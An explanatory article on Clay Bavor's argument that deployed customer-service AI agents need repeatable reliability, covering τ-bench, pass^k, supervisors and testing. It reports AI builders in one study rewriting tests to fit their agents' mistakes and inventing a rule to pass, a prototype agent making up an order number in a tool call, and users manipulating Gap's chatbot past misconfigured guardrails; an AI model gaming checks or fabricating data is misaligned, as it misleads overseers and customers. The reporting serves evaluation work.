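# Clay Bavor on the reliability and consistency of deployed AI agents

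## Why Bavor says one success is not enough

Clay Bavor is a co-founder of Sierra, a San Francisco company that builds AI agents for customer service. He argues that companies should judge an agent by whether it does the same job correctly repeatedly, because an agent that succeeds once, for example in a sales demonstration, may fail the next customer who asks for the same thing. According to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Clay Bavor*, he spent 18 years at Google, where he led product and design for Workspace (Gmail, Docs and Drive), started Google Lens, ran virtual-reality projects and ended as head of Google Labs. He left in March 2023 to found Sierra with Bret Taylor, a friend from their early years at Google who had since been co-chief executive of Salesforce.

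Sierra's agents serve a client company's customers, by chat or telephone, under the client's own brand. When Sierra launched publicly in February 2024, it named WeightWatchers, SiriusXM, Sonos and the shoe brand OluKai as early clients, and typical jobs were changing a subscription or exchanging a pair of sandals. Banks, insurers and hospitals have joined since. In Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), which announced a funding round at a $30 billion valuation, Bavor and Taylor gave the company's own figure of over $400 million for annual recurring revenue, roughly a year's income at the current rate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, described the valuation as almost double the company's value in May.

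One recent contract shows how many calls AI agents may handle. Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*, reported that the US insurer Guardian Life will use Sierra for about a million calls a year to check dental benefits, along with payments and questions about claims. Guardian signed the deal only in November 2026, so this volume is planned, and it has not shared any targets for the agents' performance. Sierra sells the remedy for the problem that Bavor describes.

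### Why the same request can end differently

Bavor uses "AI agent" to mean software built on a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that pursues a goal over several steps and can act as well as talk. In Sierra's *The Guide to AI Agents*, a primer from May 2024, he and Taylor distinguished agents, which do the work themselves, from applications, which help a person do it.

When a customer asks to return a pair of shoes, the model receives the conversation so far and the company's policy, the written rules the agent must follow, such as a 30-day limit on returns. It also receives a list of tools, which are functions it can call to read or change the company's records. The model then either writes a message to the customer or calls a tool, for instance to look up an order. If it calls a tool, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the conversation,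 and the model takes another turn. This continues until the agent issues the refund, declines it or passes the customer to a person.

Bavor described the difficulties of this arrangement in an August 2024 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*. Sequoia is an investor in Sierra, and the interviewers did not press him hard. He said better models will still need tools, because no model can know from its training where a particular customer's parcel is. He also said a company's practice can differ from its written policy. A company with a 30-day return policy might accept returns for up to 45 days from a previous customer. Often the real rules were unwritten and known only to four or five long-serving employees, which makes it hard for an agent to apply them consistently.

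The model itself is another reason one success is not enough. Bavor said that ordinary software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Language models are non-deterministic, which means they can give different outputs for the same input. This is because a model generates text one fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An unusual pick early on changes what follows. In a plain chatbot this may only change the phrasing, but in an agent it can determine whether the agent checks an order before refunding it.

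Developers can make the software always take the most likely fragment, which removes much of this randomness. Customers' requests still vary, because customers "may say anything in any way", as Bavor put it. A web form makes every customer fill in the same fields, but an agent might get an order number and the word "return" from one person and three paragraphs about blisters from another, with the receipt mentioned at the end.

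In Sierra's *The Agent Development Life Cycle*, a June 2024 post for engineers, Bavor and Taylor called agents non-deterministic and said that modest changes to the input produce dramatically different results. An agent could have either problem without the other, failing only when a customer words a request oddly or handling every wording but varying from one run to the next. A customer can't tell which problem has occurred, but a tester can check for the first by repeating identical conversations and for the second by rewording them. Bavor and Taylor also wrote that prompts written for one model rarely produce the same results on a more powerful one, so an upgrade can alter an agent that was working well.

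Small chances of error also add up within a single job. If a return takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole return goes right about 95% of the time (0.99^5).

### "A million times reliably"

Bavor's central claim is that an agent has to handle real conversations "a million times reliably". He made it in the Sequoia interview while explaining τ-bench, a test of agents that Sierra's researchers had published that June. He said existing tests mostly set an agent a single task and checked whether it did the job. In real conversations, which are messier, the agent has to ask clarifying questions, gather information and use its tools properly.

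That is an impossible standard if read literally. Even an agent that failed only once in a million conversations, on average, would have about a 37% chance of getting through a million of them without a failure. Bavor presumably didn't mean it literally, since he said in the same interview that agents will make mistakes. He didn't say what error rate a company should accept. The phrase makes more sense as a point about volume, since even a very low error rate produces many errors when an agent has enough conversations.

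If 1% of Guardian's million calls a year went wrong, that would be 10,000 failures, or about 27 a day. To get down to one a day, the agents would have to succeed on more than 99.96% of calls. The numbers are larger across Sierra's whole business. Mason (2026), in *Sierra acquires Anon*, wrote that the company's agents "already handle billions of customer interactions each year". This is again a company figure, but if each interaction were one job, a 1% failure rate would mean tens of millions of failures a year. These sums don't estimate how often Sierra's agents actually fail. Nor should a call that the agent passes to a person count as a failure, since handing over a hard case may be the right thing to do, and the harmful cases are those the agent settles wrongly.

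The same arithmetic explains why a successful demonstration proves little. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance of getting through one demonstration and about a 90% chance of getting through ten in a row. To be 95% sure that the true failure rate is below 1%, a buyer would need to watch about 300 representative conversations without a failure. Taylor made this point informally in Semafor's *The company using AI to change customer service* (2024), saying that a demo is very easy to make in this field and that the hard part is getting something to work at scale.

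Any such count also depends on what a company treats as a success. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026), based on an interview with Bavor, distinguishes bookings from completed screenings in its headline and gives the latter as the next thing to measure. An agent could book appointments without error all year and the clinic might still see few extra patients.

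Bavor held the underlying view before he had the slogan. In the Semafor interview, in February 2024, he described Sierra's layers of protection against hallucination (a model's false statements) and conceded that there was "no guarantee because AI is non-deterministic". The Guide, three months later, comes close to putting the view in writing but doesn't quite do so. In it, Bavor and Taylor ask how a company can trust an agent that acts on its own, and they answer with fixed rules, monitoring and further agents that check the first. They also use the word "reliable", but they don't mention that an agent might handle a request correctly today and wrongly tomorrow.

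That idea appears in writing in the life-cycle post, published eleven days after the Guide. The two founders say that many applications built on language models are magical 90% of the time and "hallucinate and go haywire" the other 10%. They cite no measurement for the split, and it reads like a figure of speech. If it held for an agent taking a million calls a year, 100,000 of those calls would go wrong.

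### Two failures

Bavor gave Sequoia's interviewers two examples of what can go wrong. The better-known but weaker example is an Air Canada chatbot that he thought ran on a language model "and apparently not much else". As he told it, the chatbot made up a bereavement policy more generous than the real one. A grieving customer claimed the refund, the airline refused, and the case "went all the way to court" over something like 500 Canadian dollars.

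The Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports the outline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced rate.

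Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Christopher Rivers, a member of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, replied that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and that it made "no difference" whether a static page or a chatbot supplied it. The tribunal decided the case on written submissions and awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Bavor's figure of $500 may be in US dollars. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, a Canadian legal report in National Magazine, gives the refund as $483, roughly the US-dollar value of the damages.

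The larger problem is the word "AI", because the chatbot may not have used a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was. But National Magazine quotes an airline spokesperson as saying that the company developed it before generative AI became available, and Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *A Word of Caution*, the law firm McMillan suggests that it may have been a rule-based system with an inaccurate or outdated script. If so, the case illustrates nearly the opposite of what Bavor wanted, since a faulty script is perfectly consistent and would have given every bereaved customer the same wrong answer. Repeatability is useful only when the repeated answer is right, and Bavor's standard implicitly requires both. The case still shows that a company can be held responsible for what its chatbot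 says. The tribunal didn't need to know how the chatbot produced its answer, and would hardly have been more lenient if the answer had come from a language model.

The second example comes from Sierra's own work and fits the argument much better. The company had given an early prototype a returns process of about five steps. When a customer opened with something like "I need to return my order", the agent would skip to step five and call the function that returns the shoes. That function required a username and an order number, which the agent didn't have, so it made up johndoe@example.com and 123-4567.

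Here the agent used its hallucination in a tool call, which can change a record before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's false statement does harm if a customer believes it. This call would probably have done no harm, since a real order system would have found no such customer, but a more plausible order number might have belonged to someone. Bavor didn't say how often the prototype did this, or whether it sometimes completed the same return correctly.

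### What Bavor conceded

Bavor told Sequoia's interviewers in 2024 that hallucination was "still an unsolved area", although Sierra and others had made huge progress. Later he asked how a company with millions of AI conversations a year would know when its agent got something wrong, "which it inevitably will". He claimed that Sierra's platform had reduced the risks enough for companies to put agents in front of customers safely and at scale, but he stopped short of saying it had solved all of these problems.

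One natural standard for how reliable an agent needs to be is the people who do the job now, and they are not consistent either. Bavor passed on a story about a call-centre worker whose ratings were terrible in about one conversation in three because the worker was meowing like a cat in those conversations. He had no general error rate for human staff and gave none for Sierra's agents. He did report a resolution rate, the share of enquiries settled without a person, of more than 70% at one client, and customer satisfaction of around 4.5 out of 5. Neither figure measures how often agents make mistakes, and a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids may well give the top rating.

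## How τ-bench and pass^k measure consistency

To find out whether an agent can do the same job correctly repeatedly, a tester has to give it the job several times and check each result. Sierra's researchers designed τ-bench to do this. It puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer, gives it tools and a policy, and checks what the agent has done to the company's records by the end. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) set out the design in *τ-bench*, a conference paper whose first version appeared in June 2024. Bavor isn't one of its four authors, but they thank him for comments on drafts.

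### The Mei Davis task

One retail task concerns a customer called Mei Davis, who has received a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. The language model GPT-4 plays her, following a hidden instruction. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two items for the cheapest versions, and she should mention both requests together. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The instruction also describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

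The agent has only the shop's policy, its tools and whatever the customer types. It needs to find Mei's order, look up the cheaper versions and notice that the policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she can't make both a return and an exchange. Returning the bottle gets her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64, so the agent should tell her both figures, ask her to confirm, and then call the return tool with the right order number, item number and credit card.

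When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct outcome, which the researchers worked out beforehand. The trial succeeds only if the two match exactly and the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that returns the bottle but omits the second figure gets zero. How the agent reaches the outcome doesn't matter, as Bavor stressed in his interview with Sequoia Capital. It can look up records in any order, as long as it takes no more than 30 actions.

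This scoring is quick and needs no human judge, but it works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. The researchers wrote an instruction, ran GPT-4 Turbo on it, read the conversation and reworded the instruction until they could find no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task the model rarely or never completed. They concede that tuning the tasks with one model may have introduced some bias.

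They also warn that a passing score is necessary but not sufficient for good conduct. An agent that returned Mei's bottle without asking her to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass, because the database would look the same. The opposite mistake happens too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in a successor test, τ²-bench, which the model Opus 4.5 failed because it had found a loophole in the policy that suited the customer better. (An airline might have sided with the scoring program.)

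τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The airline's rules are harder, with baggage allowances that depend on both the passenger's membership tier and the cabin. The software enforces some rules itself, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. It leaves others to the agent, so the booking tool will accept whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

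### Counting repeated successes

When the researchers rerun the Mei Davis task, the instruction, policy and starting database stay the same, but GPT-4 words her messages differently. In their experiments, they set the agent to always choose the most likely next fragment of text and let the simulated customer vary at random, so most of the variation between trials probably began with the customer's wording. Some may still have come from the agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding in computer arithmetic and server load among the reasons a model can vary at that setting. τ-bench therefore tests sensitivity to wording and variation between identical runs together, and a company can't tell from a poor score which of them to fix.

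Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k trials of the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. They contrasted it with pass@k, an older measure from code generation, which is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run ten attempts through automatic checks and keep the one that works, but a customer whose refund went to the wrong card gets no benefit from nine other attempts that would have gone right. The transcript of Bavor's interview has him calling Sierra's measure "pass@k", the name of the older measure. He may have misspoken, or the transcriber may have misheard him.

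If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the researchers estimate the two measures as follows, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials of one task. There are 70 ways to choose 4 of the 8 trials, and 15 of those groups contain neither failure, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any 4 trials include at least 2 successes.

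A common shortcut, which Schmid's *Pass@k vs Pass^k* gives as the formula for pass^k, is to raise the success rate to the power k. Here that would give 0.75^4, or about 32%. Over many batches of eight trials, the results of the researchers' formula average out to the true value, while those of the shortcut average too high. When k equals the number of trials, as with pass^8 over eight trials, a single failure reduces a task's score to zero under the researchers' formula.

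### The results in June 2024

Yao and colleagues tested 12 language models, all now long out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, completing 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus completed 44.2% and 34.7%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 20.0% and 10.8%. GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was below 25%. *τ-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of the test, called this a "staggering 60% drop", measured relative to the single-trial score of 61.2%.

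The researchers also removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions to see how much the model used it. Its retail average fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that it completed most of those tasks using common sense. In the airline tasks, where common sense is little help with baggage rules, its average fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

The τ-bench paper examines the 40 failures from one GPT-4o trial of each retail task. A typo or ambiguity in the customer's instruction caused four of them. In 20 of the other 36, the agent got a detail wrong in a tool call, or its message to the customer had wrong or missing information. In one of these, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent failed to find the only suitable lamp in stock. In another nine, the agent made the wrong decision, usually because it misunderstood a rule. One customer wanted to exchange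 two items, which the policy required the agent to do in a single call, but the agent exchanged one item first and then could not exchange the other. In the last seven, the agent did only part of the job, such as correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it corrected on all of them.

Bavor's prototype invented an order number, and the models tested on τ-bench made similar errors. In the retail tasks, GPT-4o made about one tool call with a nonexistent customer, product, order or item number for every two tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo made about two per task. These findings don't directly explain inconsistency, because the researchers read only one trial of each task and couldn't see whether the same agent would have got it right in another trial.

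The simulated customer could also have caused failures by straying from its instruction. The researchers read samples of 50 failed airline conversations for each of four ways of running the simulator and blamed it for at most 4% of the failures in any sample. That check didn't show whether the tasks were sound. Rabanser and colleagues later used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

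Bavor told his interviewers that language models "on their own" did an "absolutely terrible job" on τ-bench, and that this was why companies needed something like Agent OS, Sierra's platform. The results support his claim about the models but not his claim that companies need such a platform, because the researchers tested models with simple tool-calling software and did not test Sierra's product. Sierra wrote in its announcement that its own agents had "a broader set of capabilities" but gave no τ-bench score for them.

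### Where Bavor's arithmetic goes wrong

Bavor explained the drop from 61% to 25% by multiplication: "0.61 to the eighth power is about 25 percent." It is actually about 2%, so multiplication doesn't explain the drop, though 25% is roughly what the researchers measured.

The 2% figure applies to eight customers who call with unrelated requests, each drawn at random from the retail tasks. Each call has a 61% chance of going well regardless of the others, so the chance that all eight go well is 0.61^8, or about 2%. Pass^8 is the chance of eight successes on the same request, averaged over the requests. If the agent almost always handles a request correctly, all eight calls will probably go well, and if it almost always gets the request wrong, probably none will. Sierra's announcement correctly describes the result as a 25% chance of resolving "8 cases of the same issue with different customers".

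The same shortcut, raising the average success rate to the power k, is accurate when there is only one task. Anthropic's guide uses it for an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The guide also points out that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. The average is 70%, and 0.7 cubed is 34%, but the true pass^3 is 43%. Raising each task's rate to the power k and then averaging gives a higher result than averaging first, unless every task has the same success rate.

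With an average of 61%, the gap can be enormous. These four imaginary agents all have that average:

| Success rates across tasks | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% on every task | 2% | 99.9% |
| 100% on a quarter of tasks, 48% on the rest | 25% | 99.6% |
| 100% on half of tasks, 22% on the rest | 50% | 93% |
| 100% on 61% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 61% | 61% |

The mixture in the second row happens to reproduce GPT-4o's two retail figures, though many other mixtures would too.

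GPT-4o's success rate varied a great deal from task to task. Sierra's *tau-bench* code repository lists the model's retail scores as 60.4% for one trial, 49.1% for two, 43.0% for three and 38.3% for four. If every task had been equally hard for the model, its score for four trials would have been about 13%.

Dividing each score by the one before it gives the chance that a run of successes will continue. After one success at a task, GPT-4o had an 81% chance of succeeding at it again (0.491/0.604). The chance was 88% after two successes and 89% after three. A success is evidence that the task is easy for the agent, so it is a better sign of future success than Bavor's multiplication implies. But one success still isn't enough for a company to rely on, since few shops would let an agent issue refunds if it had a 19% chance of getting the next identical request wrong.

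The first two scores also give an estimate of how much success rates varied between tasks. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, the standard deviation is about 36 percentage points (the square root of 0.491 − 0.604^2). This variation limits how well the average applies to other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise between trials of one task from the differences between tasks. Repeating the trials reduces only the noise. By their formula, a standard deviation of 36 points over 115 tasks leaves a standard error of at least 3 points in the average, however often the tester repeats each task. This calculation assumes the tasks are a random sample of what customers ask for, but Sierra's researchers made them up.

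### What a thousand conversations would look like

After reaching the 25% figure, Bavor asked his interviewers to imagine a thousand of these conversations and concluded that "you're so far off from being able to rely on this thing". He was right, but he didn't need pass^k to show it, because the expected number of failures depends only on the average success rate. If customers' requests resemble the test's, each of the four agents in the table, with an average of 61%, should fail in about 390 of a thousand conversations.

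Pass^k helps show whether an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks or occur unpredictably. If an agent always succeeds on 61% of tasks and always fails on the rest, a company can identify the requests the agent can't handle and send them to people, leaving it with only those it gets right. If the agent succeeds 61% of the time on every task, this won't help, because it will still fail 39% of the time on whichever requests it keeps. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction, and argue that unpredictable failures on a tenth of tasks may be tolerable in an assistant but not in an agent that works alone.

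Clustered failures are worse for customers with an affected request, since calling back won't help them, but testers can find these failures much more easily. Two or three trials would expose a task that always fails, while a task that fails one time in fifty could easily pass eight trials in a row.

Pass^k on its own can't separate an inconsistent agent from a consistently bad one. A task that the agent always fails adds nothing to pass^k, and a task that it completes half the time adds almost nothing to pass^8. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately as (2p − 1)^2 for a task with success rate p, which equals 1 whether the agent always fails or always succeeds. Pass^k is closer to what Bavor asks for, an agent that is right every time, but a company needs to read it alongside the average success rate because the two can differ widely. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko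 and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 507 business tasks in which the models Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 were 9 points apart in average success rate and 30 points apart on pass^20.

Eight trials are also very few compared with "a million times reliably". An agent that succeeds at a task 99.9% of the time has a pass^8 above 99% on it, which looks almost perfect. Measuring an error rate that low would take thousands of trials of each task. In 2024 one retail trial with GPT-4o cost about 61 cents, including the simulated customer, so even a thousand trials of each of the 115 tasks would have cost around $70,000.

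## What Bavor says companies must build and do

Bavor concluded from the τ-bench results that "much more sophisticated agent architectures are needed" before a company can safely put an agent in front of anyone. An architecture here is the software around the language model that controls what the model sees, when it runs and what happens to its output. He told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that building one was "in large part an engineering challenge", though he expected better models to help too. If he was right, companies could combine existing models with document search, planning steps and checks instead of waiting for a research breakthrough.

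The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the results. Low scores for models on their own mean that something has to improve, but it could be the models. A direct test would run the same model on τ-bench twice, once alone and once inside Agent OS. Sierra gave no score for its own agents in its 2024 announcement or in its later posts *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* and *𝜏-knowledge*, a 2026 extension of the test to banking documents. It can presumably produce such a score, because *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents* lists τ-bench among the evaluations Sierra uses to improve its agents.

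The nearest thing to a comparison is *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Sierra's researchers that thanks Bavor for his support. The researchers asked AI systems to build customer-service agents from a business's records, with a limit on what each conversation could cost. The best system's agents passed 23.9% of the test conversations, while agents that an expert built with a model's help passed 82.2%. Design evidently matters a great deal under a tight budget, but the expert had helped write the benchmark and already knew the correct policies, and the agents weren't Sierra's product. The researchers also write that, with no limit on cost or choice of model, giving a leading model the policy and tools "makes a perfectly good agent", so the case for an elaborate architecture rests partly on cost.

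Bavor later described the work as closer to research. In a 2025 podcast interview, Acquired's *How is AI Different Than Other Technology Waves?*, he said it was "not a simple matter of programming" and involved repeatedly proposing and testing hypotheses.

### During a conversation

Agent OS breaks a job into smaller ones. Bavor said that a single skill might take five to ten calls to different models with different prompts, because a model reasons better when it has less to handle at once. Sierra was using more than 15 models by December 2025, according to its *Constellation of models*. Splitting a job also creates more places for errors, so the smaller calls have to be much more reliable than the large one they replace, or something has to catch their mistakes. Using many suppliers also means that an agent may start to behave differently when one supplier has an outage and the platform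 switches to another model, a problem Sierra's engineers discuss in *Preserving agent behavior while serving LLMs reliably*.

Guardrails are the simplest of Bavor's remedies. In Sierra's life-cycle post, he and Taylor describe a developer giving an agent a goal, such as helping a customer return an order, and fixed rules it can't break, such as a 30-day limit. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so a return on day 31 doesn't go through, however the customer words the request or the model interprets it. This is the only remedy that could plausibly work a million times in a row, but it covers only what a developer can write as an exact rule, and it will apply a wrong rule just as consistently. Bavor still recommended it a year later. In the conference conversation *Rise of the AI Architect*, Bavor and Fanelli (2025) discussed using fixed behaviour for legally required wording while leaving the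 agent free to handle changes of topic.

Other limits need judgement. One Sierra client in a business close to healthcare wanted its agent to discuss all its products without giving medical advice, and no list of forbidden words can separate the two. Sierra handles such limits with supervisors, which are additional model calls that check the agent's work during the conversation. Bavor compared them to Jiminy Cricket looking over the agent's shoulder. They check whether a reply is factual, whether it amounts to medical or financial advice, and whether the customer is trying to trick the agent. According to Sierra, one supervisor screens the customer's messages and others check the agent's replies and actions. On risky topics, supervisors can block a reply, pass the customer to a person or end the conversation.

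Sierra's staff also write in that post that the goal should be "bounded error rates" instead of perfect obedience, with the least tolerance for fraud and the most for matters of tone. They point out that at scale, a hallucination rate of one in ten thousand means one hallucination every day. Bounded error rates are a more usable standard than "a million times reliably", but they don't give a figure for any of the bounds.

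### How much a supervisor can add

Suppose an agent handles 90% of conversations correctly and a supervisor catches and fixes 80% of its errors. Of every 1,000 conversations, 100 start to go wrong and the supervisor fixes 80, so the success rate rises to 98%. The chance of eight independent successes in a row rises from 43% to 85%. A second supervisor that caught and fixed 80% of the remaining errors would raise the success rate to 99.6% and the chance of eight in a row to 97%.

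A second supervisor helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If the agent misreads a rule about exchanges, both supervisors may misread it the same way, since they are given the same policy. If they do, customers who request that kind of exchange will get the wrong answer every time. Sierra uses different models for different supervisors, which should help, but different models can still misread a rule the same way.

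The other problem is false alarms, since a model that reviews a correct answer can wrongly reject it. If the supervisor in the example also spoiled 5% of the 900 good conversations, the success rate would be 93.5% instead of 98%. False alarms matter more when the agent is better. If the agent is right 99% of the time, it makes only ten errors per 1,000 conversations, and the supervisor fixes eight of them. The supervisor then does more harm than good if it spoils more than about 0.8% of the good conversations. It could pass doubtful cases to a person instead, but then the company pays for staff to handle conversations that were going well.

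Bavor bases his argument for supervisors on his claim that language models are "better at detecting errors in their own output" than at avoiding them. He compared this to proofreading an email, and said that telling a model to act as a supervisor seems to make it read more closely. He gave no measurements, but he mentioned Reflexion, a method from one of Sierra's researchers in which an agent pauses to review its work before continuing.

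The claim is most plausible when checking the work is easier than doing it. A supervisor can catch the order number that Sierra's prototype invented just by noticing that the customer never gave one. Catching the mistake of the τ-bench agent that overlooked the only suitable lamp in stock is harder, because the supervisor would have to search the stock again and might overlook the same lamp.

Some results from Shi and colleagues count against relying on a model's own checks. The AI systems in their study could write tests for the agents they were building, and when an agent failed a test, they commonly changed the test to fit the agent's mistake. One system couldn't find a document that the business's records mentioned, so it invented the missing rule, put it into a test and adjusted the agent until it passed. Checking software they had built differs from supervising a conversation, but a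 supervisor that shares the agent's misunderstanding would also approve its mistakes. A more encouraging result came from an experiment with telecom tasks, where a one-line hint to sort requests by purpose and review tool calls raised the score from 31% to 67%. Because the hint recommended both, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from reviewing.

A company could measure its supervisors by comparing their verdicts with known correct outcomes. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing automatic evaluators of agents' work, uses τ-bench's retail tasks, which have such outcomes. This comparison would give the share of errors a supervisor catches and its rate of false alarms. Sierra's descriptions of its supervisors include neither figure.

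Companies also have to set up safeguards properly. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that users got the clothing company Gap's chatbot, which runs on Sierra's software, to talk about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that Sierra apologised to Gap. Sierra's head of communications blamed a "bad actor" who had attacked more than a dozen clients' agents. According to EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, she said Sierra's system stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, where someone had "inadvertently misconfigured" the guardrails. If so, trying the same attacks on Gap's agent before launch might have exposed the faulty set-up.

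### Before release

Bavor wants companies to find as many failures as they can before a customer does. In 2024 he described a simulator that replays hundreds or thousands of conversation snippets against a client's agent to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The client's experts also try to break the agent. They know the company's unwritten rules, which the agent has to apply without revealing them to a customer who asks.

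Results from τ^τ-bench provide some evidence that asking these people matters. In some of its tasks, a simulated client was the only source for 20 to 25 of the requirements. Agents whose builders asked the client nothing scored 0.16 on average, and those whose builders asked at least four questions scored 0.50. Builders that ask more questions may also be better in other ways, so the questions may not account for the whole difference.

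By 2025 the simulations had grown, and Bavor told Fanelli that Sierra ran tens or hundreds of thousands of simulated conversations before an agent first went live. These used dozens of invented personalities with their own accounts and devices. For instance, a simulated customer with a broken alarm might need to know whether an amber light is on. If 100,000 conversations that resembled real ones produced no failures, a company could be 95% sure that the true failure rate was below about 0.003%. But Bavor didn't say how many of the conversations the agents failed.

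The weak point of these tests is how closely the simulated users resemble real customers. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* acknowledges that simulated users are often error-prone, and an audit of the ones Sierra used found that some ended conversations too early. A hundred thousand conversations may also contain only a few hundred different problems. Rerunning them shows whether the agent handles those problems consistently, but not how it will handle one that nobody thought of.

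In their life-cycle post, Bavor and Taylor also describe a precaution for problems that testing misses. Agent OS saves each release as a fixed snapshot of the code, prompts, model versions and reference documents, so a company can immediately return to the previous release. The snapshot includes more than the code because a new model or an edited help page can also change an agent's behaviour.

### After release

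Once an agent is live, the client's customer-service staff review a sample of its conversations every day. Bavor said Sierra fills the sample with conversations that are likely to contain problems, because a company learns little from reading a hundred good ones. Reviewers might point out that the agent used too many exclamation marks or misread a warranty. Developers then correct the agent and turn the conversation into a test, which they run before every later release.

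In 2025 Bavor mentioned a client whose team reviews a couple of hundred conversations a day. A company with a million calls a year, the volume that Guardian plans, gets about 2,740 a day. If 1% went wrong, 200 calls chosen at random would include about two of the 27 failures, while a sample weighted to make failures five times as common would include about ten. The weighted sample is better for finding faults, but a manager who treated it as representative would think that 5% of calls were failing. This sample can also miss errors that the selection method doesn't recognise, such as a forbidden refund that pleased the customer. A company therefore also needs to review some randomly chosen conversations.

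Bavor and Taylor claim in the life-cycle post that the permanent tests ensure an agent "never makes the same mistake twice". By Bavor's reasoning, a non-deterministic agent can pass a test and still make the mistake later. If a correction reduces an error from every conversation to one in ten, the agent will pass a single run of the new test 90% of the time. Running the test 30 times would expose the remaining fault about 96% of the time. Rewording a prompt can't justify their claim, though a fix made in ordinary code could.

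The routine has remained in use since 2024, but AI now does more of it. In *Agents as a Service*, a March 2026 Sierra post, Bavor and Taylor introduced Ghostwriter, an agent that analyses real conversations, finds possible improvements, tests them and prepares them for review. The low scores on τ^τ-bench are a reason to take that review seriously. The benchmark tested general coding tools working alone, so the results don't measure Ghostwriter. But those tools wrote poor tests and rarely asked the client anything, and a human reviewer would need to look for the same faults.

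### The jobs he would give an agent

When asked in 2024 what a company could trust a well-designed agent to do, Bavor listed jobs from simple to consequential. He started with answering questions, then advising a customer whose shoes didn't fit on what to buy instead, then troubleshooting, such as working out why a Sonos speaker wouldn't connect. The most consequential job he listed was talking to subscribers who want to cancel, where the agent asks why they are leaving and offers them other plans. When an interviewer specified an agent "with a high 𝛕-bench score", Bavor joked about what its score over repeated trials would be, but he set no minimum score for any of these jobs.

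Retention is an odd job to put at the trusted end of the list because a correct result is hard to define. A return either follows the policy or doesn't, but two subscribers can get the same offer and make different choices, and keeping a customer who really wanted to leave is a success only for the company. Bavor thought agents did well at retention partly because they were consistent, asking follow-up questions that an impatient employee might skip. A company could check whether agents do this by reading transcripts, but not by measuring the share of subscribers who stay.

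In 2025 Bavor advised companies to begin with one valuable task, even a narrow one. An early client started with returns, and Sierra celebrated an agent that answered the phone, arranged replacement shoes and supplied a return label. Starting narrow also makes consistency easier to test, because there are fewer kinds of request to repeat. By November 2026 he was describing longer jobs, in which an agent follows a patient's case for days or weeks.

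### Resolution rates and satisfaction

In 2024, Bavor reported an average resolution rate of over 70% and an average satisfaction score of around 4.5 out of 5. He said satisfaction was sometimes higher than for human staff, but acknowledged that staff often get the hardest cases and the angriest customers. In the 2025 Acquired interview, he said he had won a bet with Taylor that an agent would resolve more than 80% of one client's enquiries by the end of the year. Taylor had guessed 50%. These are all the company's own figures, and the resolution rates come from selected clients.

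A resolution rate of 70% could describe a very consistent agent that settles every simple request and passes on every difficult one, or an agent that settles any given request 70% of the time. An average satisfaction score can also obscure inconsistency. If seven customers in eight give an agent 5 and the eighth gives it 1, the average is still 4.5.

The definition of a resolution is also a problem. When Acquired's hosts asked whether success meant that no human got involved, Bavor replied, "That's correct. So completely gets the job done." But a customer who gives up and closes the chat, or who leaves believing a wrong answer, hasn't involved a human either.

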